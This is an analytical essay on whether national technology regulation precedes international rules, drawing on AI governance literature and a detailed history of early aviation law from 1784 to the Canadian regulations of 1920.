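# Do national rules come before international ones? Aviation, biotechnology, the internet and AI

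## What would show that national rules come first?

A parliament or ministry can regulate a new technology within its own territory, and groups of states can agree on shared rules, sometimes with an international body to oversee them. The national-first claim is that countries regulate a new technology at home first, and international institutions follow years or decades later. Aviation is a familiar example. The United States passed its first federal law regulating civil flying, the Air Commerce Act, in 1926. The Chicago Convention, the treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) still works, dates from 1944. By these two dates, national law came 18 years earlier.

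Another pair of dates gives the opposite result. In Paris in 1919, seven years before the Act, 27 states signed a general treaty on civil flying. So aviation supports or contradicts the claim depending on which rules one compares, and the same difficulty arises with other technologies.

### Why people make the claim about AI

Versions of this claim appeared in the AI literature before chatbots made the subject popular. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) held that most regulatory initiatives come from nation states trying to solve domestic problems. It added that when a problem crosses borders, national rules tend to conflict, and the trouble this causes for people and companies under more than one regime creates pressure for transnational rules. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) pointed to a database of more than 700 national entries on AI policy, kept by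 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and noted that research had naturally concentrated on the national level too.

Other writers recommend starting with national rules. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a path on which governments first build domestic regimes, with risk assessments before large training runs, audits of data centres and decisions on release. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would then harmonise and monitor those regimes. Belfield adds that the nuclear regime took decades to establish. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that American effort is best spent on domestic rules that other countries could later adopt, because chances for international cooperation may be brief and a country with working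 rules of its own is the most likely to seize them.

One could accept either recommendation even if international rules had come first, but the advice would look safer if national rules regularly preceded them. Some people also find that order reassuring, because it would mean that a late international institution is not a sign of failure.

By contrast, Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) acknowledge that the leading AI states are developing domestic regulation but argue that the risks still require international governance. They propose an international scheme that would certify whole jurisdictions against minimum standards.

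### Declarations, guidelines, statutes and treaties

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that binds people in its territory. The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine airmen and set air traffic rules. Officials fill in the detail through regulations, which also bind people because the statute authorises them.

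A treaty binds states. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists four conditions an instrument must meet to count as one: the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law governs the instrument, and it is in writing. An instrument that meets these conditions is a treaty whatever its title, so conventions, protocols and agreements can all be treaties.

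Whether a declaration is legally binding depends on what the parties intended. Negotiators often choose the word to state aspirations without taking on obligations, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. A guideline describes how to do something well and is not legally binding on its own. Guidelines, recommendations, voluntary commitments and most declarations are soft instruments.

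Treaties also come into being in stages, each with its own date. Adoption fixes the text. If the treaty is subject to ratification, a state signs to show that it is willing to continue the process. After signing, the state must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the terms do not yet bind it. The state agrees to be bound when it ratifies the treaty. The treaty starts to bind the states that have consented when it enters into force, often after a fixed number of them have done so.

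According to ICAO, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention on 7 December 1944, the required 26th ratification arrived on 5 March 1947, and the organisation came into being on 4 April 1947. The wait can be much longer: a 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations was still not in force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999.

### The choices that decide the answer

"Countries regulate first" can mean that some country did, or that the United States did. If any country counts, national rules have an advantage unrelated to how technologies develop, because one legislature can act alone, whereas a general treaty needs many governments to agree and then ratify. The Paris Convention had fourteen ratifications when it took effect, counting the British Empire as seven states. Looking only at the United States removes this advantage but treats one country's history as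 representative of all countries.

The answer also depends heavily on whether non-binding instruments count as international rules. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that the first international responses to a new technology are usually political declarations, recommendations or technical guidelines, and that the rules become more binding as the technology matures. On this account, governments at first know little about the technology's risks and benefits, and a few states hold most of the capacity to use it, so governments want different things and can agree only on weak measures. Over time, they learn more about the technology and the capacity to use it spreads to more states.

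Nuclear safety is one of Rabitz's cases. The IAEA issued non-binding safety standards in 1978, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, so international nuclear safety rules start sixteen years earlier if non-binding standards count. Rabitz also lists binding treaties from 1960 and 1963 on who pays for nuclear damage. If those are rules on nuclear safety, and not only on nuclear power, the start date moves back to 1960.

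A fair comparison needs a national law and an international agreement on the same subject. The 1926 Act and the Paris Convention are comparable because both cover registration, airworthiness, crew qualifications and traffic rules, and both include a claim of complete sovereignty over the airspace above a country. A treaty on autonomous weapons and a statute on chatbots both concern AI, but their subjects are so different that we could learn almost nothing from the date of one about whether the other came early or late.

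Dating a treaty by its entry into force rather than its adoption can be misleading. According to the United Nations guide, ratification exists partly to give states time to pass the laws that a treaty will require of them. If a country signs a treaty and passes a statute to carry it out two years before the treaty enters into force, the national rule comes first by date of legal force, even though the country passed it because of the treaty.

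European Union law is neither clearly national nor clearly international. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, listed "supranational" venues for AI regulation alongside national and global ones, with the EU's AI Act as its example. Sovereign states created the Union by treaty, which is a reason to call its law international. But the United Nations guide describes the founding Treaty of Rome as a quasi-constitution, and Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, describes the AI Act as mandatory across all member states, with a central office behind it. In practice, this is much more like a federal statute than a treaty between governments, so it is better to count EU law as national. Because this choice helps the national-first claim for AI, it needs to be stated wherever a result depends on it.

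### Three tests

No single comparison can respect all these choices, and three tests cover most of them.

The any-rule test compares the first national rule of any kind with the first international instrument of any kind, including soft instruments, using the date of adoption or signature. The binding-law test compares the first binding national rule with the first binding international rule, and a treaty counts only from its entry into force. The working-body test compares the first national regulator in operation with the first international institution in operation, so a law doesn't count until someone has taken office under it. In each test, the gap is the difference in calendar years between the two dates.

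The Air Commerce Act illustrates how the tests work, but it was not the world's first national law on flying. ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention* describes European national law before the treaty as "very limited", which implies that some existed. The figures below therefore do not settle the aviation case. They compare the Act with different treaties to show how the choice of treaty affects the result.

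The American dates fall within eight months of each other. President Coolidge approved the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. According to the FAA, today's US aviation regulator, William MacCracken took office on 11 August as head of the Aeronautics Branch, the FAA's earliest predecessor. He issued the first detailed regulations on 31 December, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*.

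The Paris Convention and the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN), which it created, both took effect on 11 July 1922. The negotiators at Chicago expected ratification to be slow, so they set up a provisional organisation. According to ICAO, the provisional council met from June 1945, almost two years before the permanent body existed.

| Test | American date | Against the Paris Convention | Against the Chicago Convention |
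|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rule | Act approved, May 1926 | Signed October 1919: the Act trails by 7 years | Signed December 1944: the Act leads by 18 years |
| Binding-law | Act approved, May 1926 | In force July 1922: the Act trails by 4 years | In force April 1947: the Act leads by 21 years |
| Working-body | Aeronautics Branch, August 1926 | ICAN, July 1922: the branch trails by 4 years | Provisional ICAO, June 1945: the branch leads by 19 years |

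Changing the test moves the result by at most three years, but using the other treaty turns a lead into a lag in every row. On the any-rule test, the result shifts by 25 years because that is the time between the two treaties.

All three tests require identifying the first international rule, and the Chicago Convention was not the first. It replaced the Paris Convention, just as ICAO replaced ICAN. The chronology in ICAO's *Building on a Strong Foundation* places the American and British rules of 1926 between the two treaties. The Paris Convention is easy to overlook. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta, 2025) draws lessons for AI from the history of aviation and cites Chicago in 1944 as the example of international cooperation, without mentioning the Paris Convention.

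There are reasons to prefer the later date. The Paris Convention was in force for only 33 states in 1940, compared with the 52 that signed at Chicago. The United States, whose statute is the national rule in this comparison, never ratified the Paris Convention and so was not bound by it. The world's current aviation institution does date from 1944 or 1947, but international rules began earlier.

### Order in time and influence

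Even correct dates don't show whether one rule shaped the other. A national law may precede a treaty without affecting it. When the treaty comes first, national legislators may use it as a model, or read it and decide to do something else.

*Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System* (2014), a dissertation on the origins of the 1926 Act, lists the 1919 convention among three influences that the people behind American regulation were responding to. In this case the earlier text did influence the later one, though responding to the convention didn't necessarily mean copying it.

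Non-binding instruments can have the same effect. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs describes a "conveyor belt" by which a voluntary international standard passes into national law, and raises the question of when this makes a country's rules stricter than its domestic politics would predict. When this happens, national law will come first on the binding-law test, because the standard was never binding, even though the substance of the law came from abroad.

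Governments can also influence a treaty without first passing a national law. The commission that wrote the Paris Convention began from drafts that the British and French governments had prepared. Those drafts were not national rules, so comparing the dates of national and international rules would miss their influence. Showing influence requires other evidence: shared wording, the same drafters, legislators' stated reasons, or a clause that incorporates a treaty into domestic law.

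### What three cases can establish

Aviation, recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms) and the internet often appear together as precedents for AI. Kulothungan and colleagues use all three. They are worth studying, but they are not a random sample of technologies. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer reports choosing them primarily because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways, and also because they differ from one another. This is a sensible way to examine a live debate but a poor way to find out what usually happens, because people tend to propose precedents that suit their argument.

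The small number of cases is also a problem. Suppose national rules came first in all three, and assume, generously, that the cases were a random sample. If national rules came first for only half of all technologies, this result would still occur one time in eight. If the true share were about 37 percent, it would occur one time in twenty. The cases are also not independent, since American institutions are prominent in all three and officials who regulate a new technology know how their predecessors handled the last one.

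Whether national rules "routinely" come first also depends on which technologies are counted. Lists of precedents rarely include technologies that never acquired an international body, or old ones whose international rules now seem ordinary. The telegraph may be one of these older technologies. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* starts its history of international technology regulation with the founding of the International Telegraph Union in 1865, whereas the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War. One clear case of international rules coming first would refute the claim that national rules always do. Showing that national rules usually come first would require choosing the list of technologies before looking at when their rules were adopted.

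## Did countries regulate flying before they agreed on international rules?

City authorities were the first to regulate flying. Jean-François Pilâtre de Rozier flew over Paris in a hot-air balloon in November 1783, and in April 1784 the city's police lieutenant, Lenoir, banned balloon flights without a special permit. *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War*, by Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt, treats his order as the first air law. Ypres, Namur and Hamburg had similar rules by 1786. In 1819 the police prefect of the Seine department required balloons to carry parachutes and banned experimental flights during the harvest.

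In 1908 the council of Kissimmee, a town in Florida, claimed control of the air above the town to a height of twenty miles, set rules for air traffic there and recommended buying an aeroplane to enforce them.

The Paris order came 114 years before the first international agreement on flying, but it was a city order rather than a national rule, so it doesn't count in any of the three tests. National governments took an interest later, when balloons began landing in other countries.

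### Balloons across borders

The first international agreement on aviation was an 1898 exchange of notes between Austria-Hungary and Germany on the legal status of military balloons that crossed their frontier. A year later, states at the Hague peace conference agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Both agreements are older than any national aviation statute that Sand and colleagues list, but they dealt only with armed forces, not civil flying.

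Border crossings soon caused trouble. In 1904 Russian guards shot down a German balloon, the *Tschudi*, while it was outside Russian territory. At least ten German balloons landed in France in 1908, carrying more than 25 aviators, most of them German officers. In March 1909 the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, ordered local officials to hold every foreign balloon until its crew had paid customs duty. They also had to record the pilot's name and any military rank, and find out whether the crew had been spying. *Right of Innocent Passage* (Macbrayne, 1956) quotes a newspaper report from that August about a German balloon that came down near Longwy. Police confiscated a camera and plates, and customs officers demanded 500 francs.

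Clemenceau's circular is the earliest national rule on flying that either history mentions. Three months before it, in December 1908, the French cabinet had already decided to invite other governments to a conference on the legal problems of air navigation.

### Why the 1910 conference failed

Delegates met in Paris from 18 May to 29 June 1910. ICAO's *The Paris Convention of 1910* names nineteen European states that attended, and Sand and colleagues also count nineteen. Macbrayne and ICAO's *History* give eighteen, possibly because they leave out France as the host, though this is a guess. Nineteen is the safer figure because a list of names supports it.

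The conference drafted a convention of 55 articles, with three annexes on aircraft markings, aircraft characteristics and traffic rules. Delegates agreed that a state could close certain zones to international flights and reserve domestic transport for its own aircraft. They also agreed that international airlines would need the consent of the states concerned. But they never settled the text of Articles 19 and 20, which dealt with how far a state could restrict foreign aircraft above its territory.

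There were three competing positions on those articles. The French jurist Paul Fauchille wanted the treaty to declare aerial navigation free, subject to whatever rights states need for their security. Germany reluctantly accepted that states had sovereignty over their airspace, but proposed that a state could restrict foreign flights only to protect its security or its inhabitants, and could not treat foreign aircraft worse than its own. Britain opposed any limit on a state's right to set conditions for flying over its territory, and offered to admit foreign aircraft as a matter of international courtesy.

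Under the German proposal, Britain could have barred German civil airships from the air above a naval dockyard only if it also barred British ones. This was hard to accept in 1910. In April of that year, Lord Montagu of Beaulieu had told the House of Lords that Germany had as many airships as all other states combined.

Participants and historians explain the breakdown differently. A sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the British government on military policy, wrote in a secret report of 1912–13 that the conference had technically failed over details of admission. It said the real cause was that Germany and others believed the air was free to all. Both Macbrayne and Sand and colleagues follow the lawyer John Cooper, who blamed the political question of equal treatment and denied that rival theories of sovereignty were responsible. Macbrayne adds that the underlying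 reason was fear of the German air fleet.

The German draft supports Cooper, since it left each state a right to restrict flights and applied only between states that joined the treaty. The sub-committee was also not neutral, because one of its members, G. M. W. Macdonogh, had spoken for Britain at the conference. Still, the two explanations are close, because a state that must treat foreign aircraft the same as its own has lost much of the practical value of sovereignty over its airspace.

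On 29 June the British delegation asked to adjourn so that its government could study the draft. Both histories report that the conference never met again, but The Spectator (1910) reported in early December that it had resumed on 29 November. The British ambassador then proposed adjourning indefinitely, and the other delegates agreed.

### What the laws of 1911 to 1914 required

After the summer adjournment, the Home Office drafted a national law, the Aerial Navigation Bill of 1910. According to the Committee of Imperial Defence, the bill opened with a claim of sovereignty over the air and covered all the subjects in the draft convention. Officials hoped it would strengthen Britain's position if negotiations resumed and encourage smaller states to follow the British example. The bill, which Parliament did not pass, would have been the fullest British air law of the period, but it took its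 scope from the international draft.

Parliament passed a much smaller law. In the spring of 1911, aeroplanes manoeuvred over the crowds at the University Boat Race, and an accident in Paris killed the French war minister. According to Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates, Home Secretary Winston Churchill told the Commons that there was no time for a general bill before the Coronation brought new crowds into the streets. The Aerial Navigation Act of 2 June 1911 allowed a Secretary of State to ban flying over chosen areas to protect the public. Offenders faced up to six months in prison, a fine of up to £200, or both.

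The Act did not require anyone to register an aircraft, have it inspected or hold a pilot's licence. When a member of parliament suggested compulsory certificates for pilots, Churchill replied that the bill was an interim measure.

An amending Act of 1913 gave Britain the power to close its airspace for reasons of defence, and also provided for compulsory landings by aircraft from abroad. Orders under the amended law then closed parts of the coast to foreign arrivals and designated landing areas. ICAO mistakenly attributes the power to close airspace to the original Act, but more than a year after that Act, the defence sub-committee complained that the government had no such power.

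The French decree of 21 November 1911 went much further than the British Act of that year. It required a permit to put an aircraft into service and a licence to pilot one. It also closed some zones to flying and barred foreign military aircraft from French territory. A more elaborate decree replaced it in December 1913.

Other governments regulated parts of flying. Several German states required pilots to hold certificates, and Austria-Hungary issued rules on aircraft licences in 1912. Connecticut passed a law on registration and licences six days after the British Act. A bill for the whole of Germany reached the Reichstag in January 1914, but the war interrupted it. In February 1913 a *Daily Mail* leading article claimed that most Continental states already had laws similar to the one Britain was considering (quoted in Airminded's *Thursday, 13 February 1913*). The newspaper was arguing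 for the British bill, and was probably referring to restrictions on foreign aircraft, which are a small part of air law.

With no general treaty, neighbours made their own arrangements. In April 1913 a German Zeppelin with military officers on board landed at Lunéville in France, apparently off course because of wind and mist, and a German biplane came down at Avricourt the same month. In an exchange of notes on 26 July, France and Germany agreed that military aircraft could cross the border only by invitation or with authorisation, and that civil pilots would need a permit from a diplomat or consul before leaving. This was the first international agreement in Europe to set conditions for civil flights, though it covered only the Franco-German border.

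### How the war settled the question of sovereignty

Cooper's *Air Transport and World Organization* says that before 1914 neither jurists nor statesmen agreed on how far a state's sovereignty extended into the air. Some wanted states to have full control, some wanted the air to be free, and others wanted states to control only the air below a certain height. Cooper says the First World War forced general acceptance of state sovereignty over the air.

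The change came mostly from the actions of neutral countries. The Netherlands prohibited flights over its territory on 3 August 1914 and later shot down foreign aircraft that ignored the ban. Switzerland announced its own ban five days later. The warring states did not contest it and generally respected it. Britain apologised for one violation of Swiss airspace but added that the apology did not recognise any "air sovereignty", even though the British government had insisted on sovereignty in 1910.

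Before the war, the British Act of 1913, the French ban on foreign military aircraft and the Franco-German notes were all based on the assumption that a state could decide who flew over its territory. States were already following this rule when the Allies began drafting a treaty in 1919, and the Allies wrote it into Article 1. On this point, national law and practice clearly shaped the international rule.

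### What the Paris Convention required

The Aeronautical Commission of the Paris Peace Conference held its first working session on 17 March 1919 and built on the draft of 1910. Governments signed the resulting convention on 13 October. ICAO counts 27 signatories out of 38 eligible states in its account of the Convention, but 26 out of 32 in its shorter *History*, and neither account lists the signatories. The difference doesn't affect the three tests, which depend on dates.

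The US Senate's *International Air Navigation* (1919) printed the text a month before the signing, when it still had 45 articles instead of the final 43. The main provisions were these:

- **Sovereignty.** Every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air above its territory, including its territorial waters.
- **Innocent passage.** In peacetime each member allows the civil aircraft of other members to fly over its territory, provided they follow the Convention's conditions. A member may close areas for military reasons or public safety, but must close them equally to its own private aircraft.
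- **Registration.** An aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it. No aircraft can have two registrations, and only nationals of a state can register an aircraft there. Members exchange copies of new entries every month.
- **Airworthiness.** Every aircraft flying internationally needs a certificate of airworthiness from its own state, and other members must recognise it.
- **Licences.** Pilots, engineers and other operating crew need certificates and licences under common standards. A state may still refuse to recognise, for flights over its own territory, a licence that another member has given to one of its nationals.

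The clause on closed areas is close to the equal treatment that Britain had refused in 1910, but this time Germany had no part in the negotiations. The September text also made it difficult for former enemies to join, because they needed either membership of the League of Nations or, until 1923, the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Aircraft from countries outside the treaty could enter only with special, temporary permission. Britain was therefore offering equal treatment to its allies and to neutral states, but not to Germany, whose airships had worried it.

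The right of innocent passage also did not let airlines run scheduled services without permission from each country on the route. Another article made international airways subject to the consent of the states they crossed, and members later amended it to cover regular airlines explicitly. Cooper concluded that the right of passage was useful only for private and occasional flights.

Eight technical annexes contained the detailed rules and had the same legal force as the articles. They covered markings, airworthiness certificates, log books, traffic rules and signals, licences, maps, weather information and customs. One set out the tests a pilot had to pass, and another specified the lights an aircraft had to carry.

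### ICAN's powers

The Convention let ICAN change the annexes without asking states to ratify each change. An amendment needed three quarters of the total possible vote and took effect once ICAN had notified the members. The articles were harder to change, because ICAN could only propose amendments by a two-thirds vote, and members then had to adopt them formally.

The voting rule favoured the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan. These five would have equal votes, just enough for the five together to outvote all other members combined. With twenty other members, for instance, each of the five would have five votes, making 25 against 20. They would still need nine votes from other members to reach the 34 required to change an annex. Spain refused to ratify because it would have had less voting power than France and Italy.

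ICAN also settled disputes about the technical rules by majority vote, collected information on weather and wireless, and arranged the publication of maps. National authorities, not ICAN, still licensed pilots and certified aircraft, using the standards in the annexes.

ICAN first met on 11 July 1922, the day the Convention took effect, and created seven sub-commissions. Its permanent secretariat started work in Paris in December. Officials from national aeronautics administrations had already begun meeting to discuss the practical problems of international flying. They held eleven conferences between 1920 and 1922, initially among Britain, France and Belgium.

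### How much national law came first?

According to both ICAO and Sand and colleagues, the Convention's provisions became part of members' national legislation. ICAO also says that earlier European air law was very limited. Sand and colleagues' survey says so in almost identical wording, so the two probably count as one opinion. This opinion fits Britain in 1911 well but fits France poorly, because the French decree already required aircraft permits and pilot licences.

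The Convention relied on national law. Each member promised to make aircraft above its territory follow the traffic rules and to punish anyone who disobeyed, which a government can hardly do without domestic legislation. Britain's Parliament, for example, passed the Air Navigation Act of 1920 to give effect to the Convention. It replaced the Act of 1911, whose powers Parliament had already extended. The first part of the new Act allowed the government to make general safety regulations by Order in Council, a form of decree.

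Britain had detailed rules on flying before the 1920 Act. An order under the Air Navigation Acts of 1911 to 1919, printed in the government's official journal, the Gazette, covered registration, licences, airworthiness, markings, log books and rules of the air. The Convention's annexes cover largely the same subjects. This overlap is not surprising, because British officials were preparing drafts for the peace conference in the same period, and it does not show which text was based on the other.

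The table below shows the results of the three tests for civil flying in Europe. The Franco-German notes have their own column because they were an international agreement but covered only two countries.

| Test | First national date | Against the Franco-German notes | Against the Paris Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rule | French customs circular, March 1909 | July 1913: national rules lead by 4 years | Signed October 1919: national rules lead by 10 years |
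| Binding-law | British Act, June 1911 | July 1913: national rules lead by 2 years | In force July 1922: national rules lead by 11 years |
| Working-body | National aeronautics administrations, by 1920 | The notes created no institution | ICAN, July 1922: national bodies lead by at least 2 years |

National rules therefore came first in Europe on every test. The longest lead is eleven years, counted from either a British statute or a French decree of the same year. The British statute did little more than keep aeroplanes away from crowds, and the French decree matches the Convention's subject much better. The lead is only two years if counted from a full British statute, the Act of 1920, to the Convention's entry into force, and Parliament passed that Act because of the Convention.

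Including military flying would reverse the first two results. Two governments agreed on a rule in the notes of 1898, eleven years before the French circular and thirteen before the British Act. Neither history records a national rule from before 1898.

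## Was the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 a purely national beginning?

The United States regulated flying late by European standards. When Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, Britain had had an aviation statute for fifteen years and the Paris Convention had been in force for almost four. *An Industry Worth Protecting* (2022) calls American aviation before the Act a "lawless frontier", apart from ineffective laws in a few states and cities. In 1922 a pilot broke no law when he flew stunts over the crowd at the dedication of the Lincoln Memorial and interrupted President Harding's speech.

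An international treaty therefore came before the first federal law, but historians long described the Act as a domestic development. Whether they were right depends on where the Act's rules came from.

### What the Act required

The Act gave most of its powers to the Secretary of Commerce, then Herbert Hoover. The U.S. Congress defined air commerce as carrying people or goods for hire, or flying in the course of a business. Anyone who did this across state or national borders had to register the aircraft, and only aircraft owned by American citizens and not registered abroad were eligible.

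To rate an aircraft's airworthiness, the Secretary could demand its design, the calculations behind it and details of the materials. He could also accept reports from the manufacturer's own qualified staff. Pilots and mechanics needed certificates and periodic examinations. The traffic rules covered safe altitudes and collisions. Unlike registration, they applied to everyone in the air. Breaking the rules carried a civil penalty of $500. Anyone refused a certificate could ask for a public hearing, which had to take place within 20 days.

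Section 6 declared that the United States had complete sovereignty over its airspace, "to the exclusion of all foreign nations". Foreign military aircraft needed authorisation from the Secretary of State. The Secretary of Commerce could admit foreign civil aircraft if their home country gave American aircraft a similar privilege, but the foreign aircraft could not carry passengers or goods for hire within the United States. For domestic flights, section 10 created a public right to fly above the minimum safe altitudes.

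Much of the Act was about helping aviation grow. It authorised the Secretary to set up airways with lights and emergency landing fields, but left airports to others. The Secretary could also publish maps, investigate accidents and make their causes public.

### The first regulations

William MacCracken, who ran the new Aeronautics Branch, had helped draft the Act while general counsel for an airmail contractor. According to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*, the first regulations came out of many conferences with pilots, operators, manufacturers, the Army, the Navy and the Post Office. Less than three weeks before they took effect, Aviation Week's *December 13, 1926* reported that a revised draft was circulating privately and that officials were still making changes.

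The regulations took effect on 31 December 1926. *The first regulations* (Parks, 2011) describes a 45-page publication with chapters on licensing, marking and operating aircraft, licensing pilots and mechanics, air traffic, and miscellaneous matters. Aircraft flown for pleasure did not need a licence, even between states. A private pilot needed ten hours of solo flying and had to fly figure eights, descend in a spiral with the engine throttled, and land within 200 feet of a line. Owners of licensed aircraft had to have them inspected every 24 hours and more thoroughly after every 100 hours of flight.

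The Branch gave the industry time to adjust. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, it gave owners, pilots and mechanics until 1 March 1927 to apply, later extended the deadline to 1 May, and let those who applied in time carry on as before until July. By the end of 1927 the Branch had licensed 1,572 pilots and 681 aircraft.

Those two totals come from *Rules of the road* (Parks, 2015), which also dates the first air traffic rules to the end of 1927, a year too late. Parks's earlier article lists traffic rules among the chapters of the December 1926 regulations, and the correct date appears in the title of the Aeronautics Branch's *Air commerce regulations, effective Dec. 31, 1926* (1926).

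### The domestic account

In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs gives a version of the older account in which foreign rules play almost no part. Several aviation bills had failed in Congress by 1925. Manufacturers distrusted one another, and supporters of states' rights feared federal control. The Kelly Airmail Act of 1925 then gave the mail routes to private contractors, which drew large investors into aviation and, in Downs's view, made some kind of federal regulation inevitable.

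A dispute over military aviation forced President Coolidge to act. After the Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm, General Billy Mitchell accused the administration of criminal neglect. Mitchell's allies in Congress wanted one department for all military and civil aviation. Coolidge had Mitchell court-martialled and asked his friend Dwight Morrow, a banker, to lead an inquiry. Morrow's board heard 99 witnesses in the autumn of 1925, rejected the single department and recommended a Bureau of Air Navigation within the Department of Commerce.

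A rival House inquiry under Florian Lampert also proposed regulating commercial flying through a Bureau of Air Navigation, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *report lampert aircraft committee* (1926). The two inquiries disagreed about the armed forces, but either could have led to a civil aviation law.

The Senate passed a short bill in December 1925. In April 1926 the House passed a much more detailed one, worded largely by MacCracken. It would have extended federal regulation to flights within a single state. Negotiators from the two chambers limited federal licensing to interstate and international flying but kept the traffic rules for everyone using the airways. Coolidge signed the resulting bill on 20 May.

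The FAA also attributes the Act to domestic causes, but it emphasises safety. In its account, people feared chaos as unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots filled the skies, and aviation businesses pressed the government for standards.

Downs and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* both quote the FAA historian Nick Komons, who credited the Act largely to Coolidge's political skill. The Eno Center omits the start of the sentence, but Downs's fuller quotation shows that Komons was explaining why Congress passed the Act in 1926. The domestic account is best at explaining this, and explains much less about why the Act contained the rules it did.

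### Seyer's case for foreign influence

The historian Sean Seyer has argued since his 2014 dissertation, *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System*, that the domestic account is incomplete. He says the Paris Convention, the constitutional division of power between the states and the federal government, and experience of flying across the Canadian border all influenced the people who shaped American regulation. According to its publisher, his book *Sovereign Skies* shows how a small group of officials, officers, engineers and industry leaders drew on earlier regulatory schemes and international principles.

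Seyer calls the mechanism "techno-regulatory peer pressure", in which a government changes its regulations to match another's so that people can use a technology across the border. An aircraft entering a country that follows the Paris Convention needs a registration and a certificate of airworthiness that the country will recognise. If the pilot's own government issues neither, the pilot needs special permission to enter. That government can remove the problem by adopting compatible rules, whether or not it joins the treaty.

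According to *Walking the Line* (Seyer, 2015), several executive departments were already drafting legislation that would be compatible with the Convention by December 1919. This is stronger evidence than a similarity between two finished texts, because it concerns the drafters' intentions.

The texts are similar too. The table compares the Act with the version of the Convention that the US Senate printed in September 1919.

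| Subject | Paris Convention | Air Commerce Act |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace | Each state has complete and exclusive sovereignty | The United States has complete sovereignty, excluding all foreign nations |
| Aircraft that companies own | The president or chairman and at least two-thirds of the directors must be nationals | The president and at least two-thirds of the directors must be citizens, and citizens must control 51 percent of the votes |
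| Second registration | Not valid | An aircraft with a foreign registration is not eligible |
| Transport for hire within the country | A state may reserve it for its own aircraft | Closed to foreign aircraft |
| Admission of foreign civil aircraft | Right of passage for members, special permission for others | Possible if the other country grants a similar privilege |
| Airworthiness standards | Minimum standards set by ICAN | Standards set by the Secretary of Commerce |

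The first row is weak evidence because many governments claimed sovereignty over their airspace before 1919, and the Americans may have put the principle into the Convention themselves. Relying on a history by ICAN's secretary general, *Regulation of International Air Navigation under the Paris Convention* (Bouve, 1935) reports that the United States proposed the principle at the drafting commission in March 1919.

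The rule on company directors is better evidence because its two-thirds figure is arbitrary. A drafter working alone could as easily have chosen half or three-quarters. German officials observed in 1929 that most countries had already adopted the principle of this article in their own laws.

The angle that defined overtaking in the American traffic rules also probably came from the Convention, or from rules based on it, and not directly from the law of the sea. Under the American rules, which Parks reproduces, an aircraft was overtaking if it approached another from directly behind or from within 70 degrees of that direction. The Convention required side lights visible from straight ahead to 110 degrees on each side, so a pilot following within exactly that 70-degree range could not see them. The collision rules for ships put the same boundary at 67.5 degrees. Other rules are weaker evidence.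 For instance, ships had long given way to traffic on their right, and both texts could have taken that rule from shipping.

There are also good reasons to think foreign influence on the Act was limited. The Act left airworthiness standards to an American official, exempted pleasure flying from registration and admitted foreign aircraft on the basis of reciprocity instead of treaty membership. In 1929 the State Department described the American regulations as "much less complex and exhaustive" than the Convention's annexes.

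Seyer's argument also does not easily explain why Congress waited until 1926 if compatible rules were so urgently needed in 1919. Most plausibly, the Convention supplied some of the Act's content, while the airmail contracts and the Mitchell affair led Congress to pass it when it did.

### Canada's rules of 1919 and 1920

Canada adopted the Convention's rules much more directly, although its leaders disliked parts of the treaty. It had already controlled flying during the war, when an order of September 1914 closed the air within ten miles of nineteen population centres and made American pilots land for inspection at one of eleven designated places. Some American pilots ignored the order, and Canadians fired on at least one American aircraft. This experience convinced the government that it could not close the border to aircraft.

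Article 5 of the draft Convention restricted aircraft from countries outside the treaty, so Canada would have had to keep American aircraft out if it joined and the United States did not. Annex H, on customs, would also have limited Canada's control of its border. Arthur Sifton, a minister in the Canadian delegation at Paris, called the provisions absurd and objected to letting a body in Europe decide Canadian affairs.

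Canada's Parliament passed the Air Board Act in June 1919, after the Canadian delegation had seen the draft Convention but before governments signed it. The Air Board's first order, of 7 July, banned low flying over towns, stunts over crowds and dropping objects from aircraft. The Board's vice-chairman, Oliver Biggar, then wrote full regulations, which the Privy Council approved by the end of December. They provided for registration, pilots' licences and certificates of airworthiness in line with the Convention, and copied its rules of the air "almost verbatim", in Seyer's words. In the printed edition of 1920, nearly every provision has a bracketed reference to the matching clause of the Convention.

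These references make Canada the clearest case of international rules shaping national ones, because no one has to infer the source from similar wording. Biggar borrowed selectively, leaving out the customs annex and having the regulations amend Canada's existing Customs Act instead.

In January 1920 Biggar took the regulations to Washington, along with an analysis of how they differed from the Convention and a report on the reservations Canada wanted. A reservation excludes or changes part of a treaty for the state that makes it. Biggar and W. Clayton Carpenter, a State Department lawyer, agreed that their governments should coordinate. Carpenter drafted three American reservations, two of which matched Canada's. One of these two kept the right to make separate flying agreements with Canada and other countries in the Western Hemisphere, and the other rejected the customs annex.

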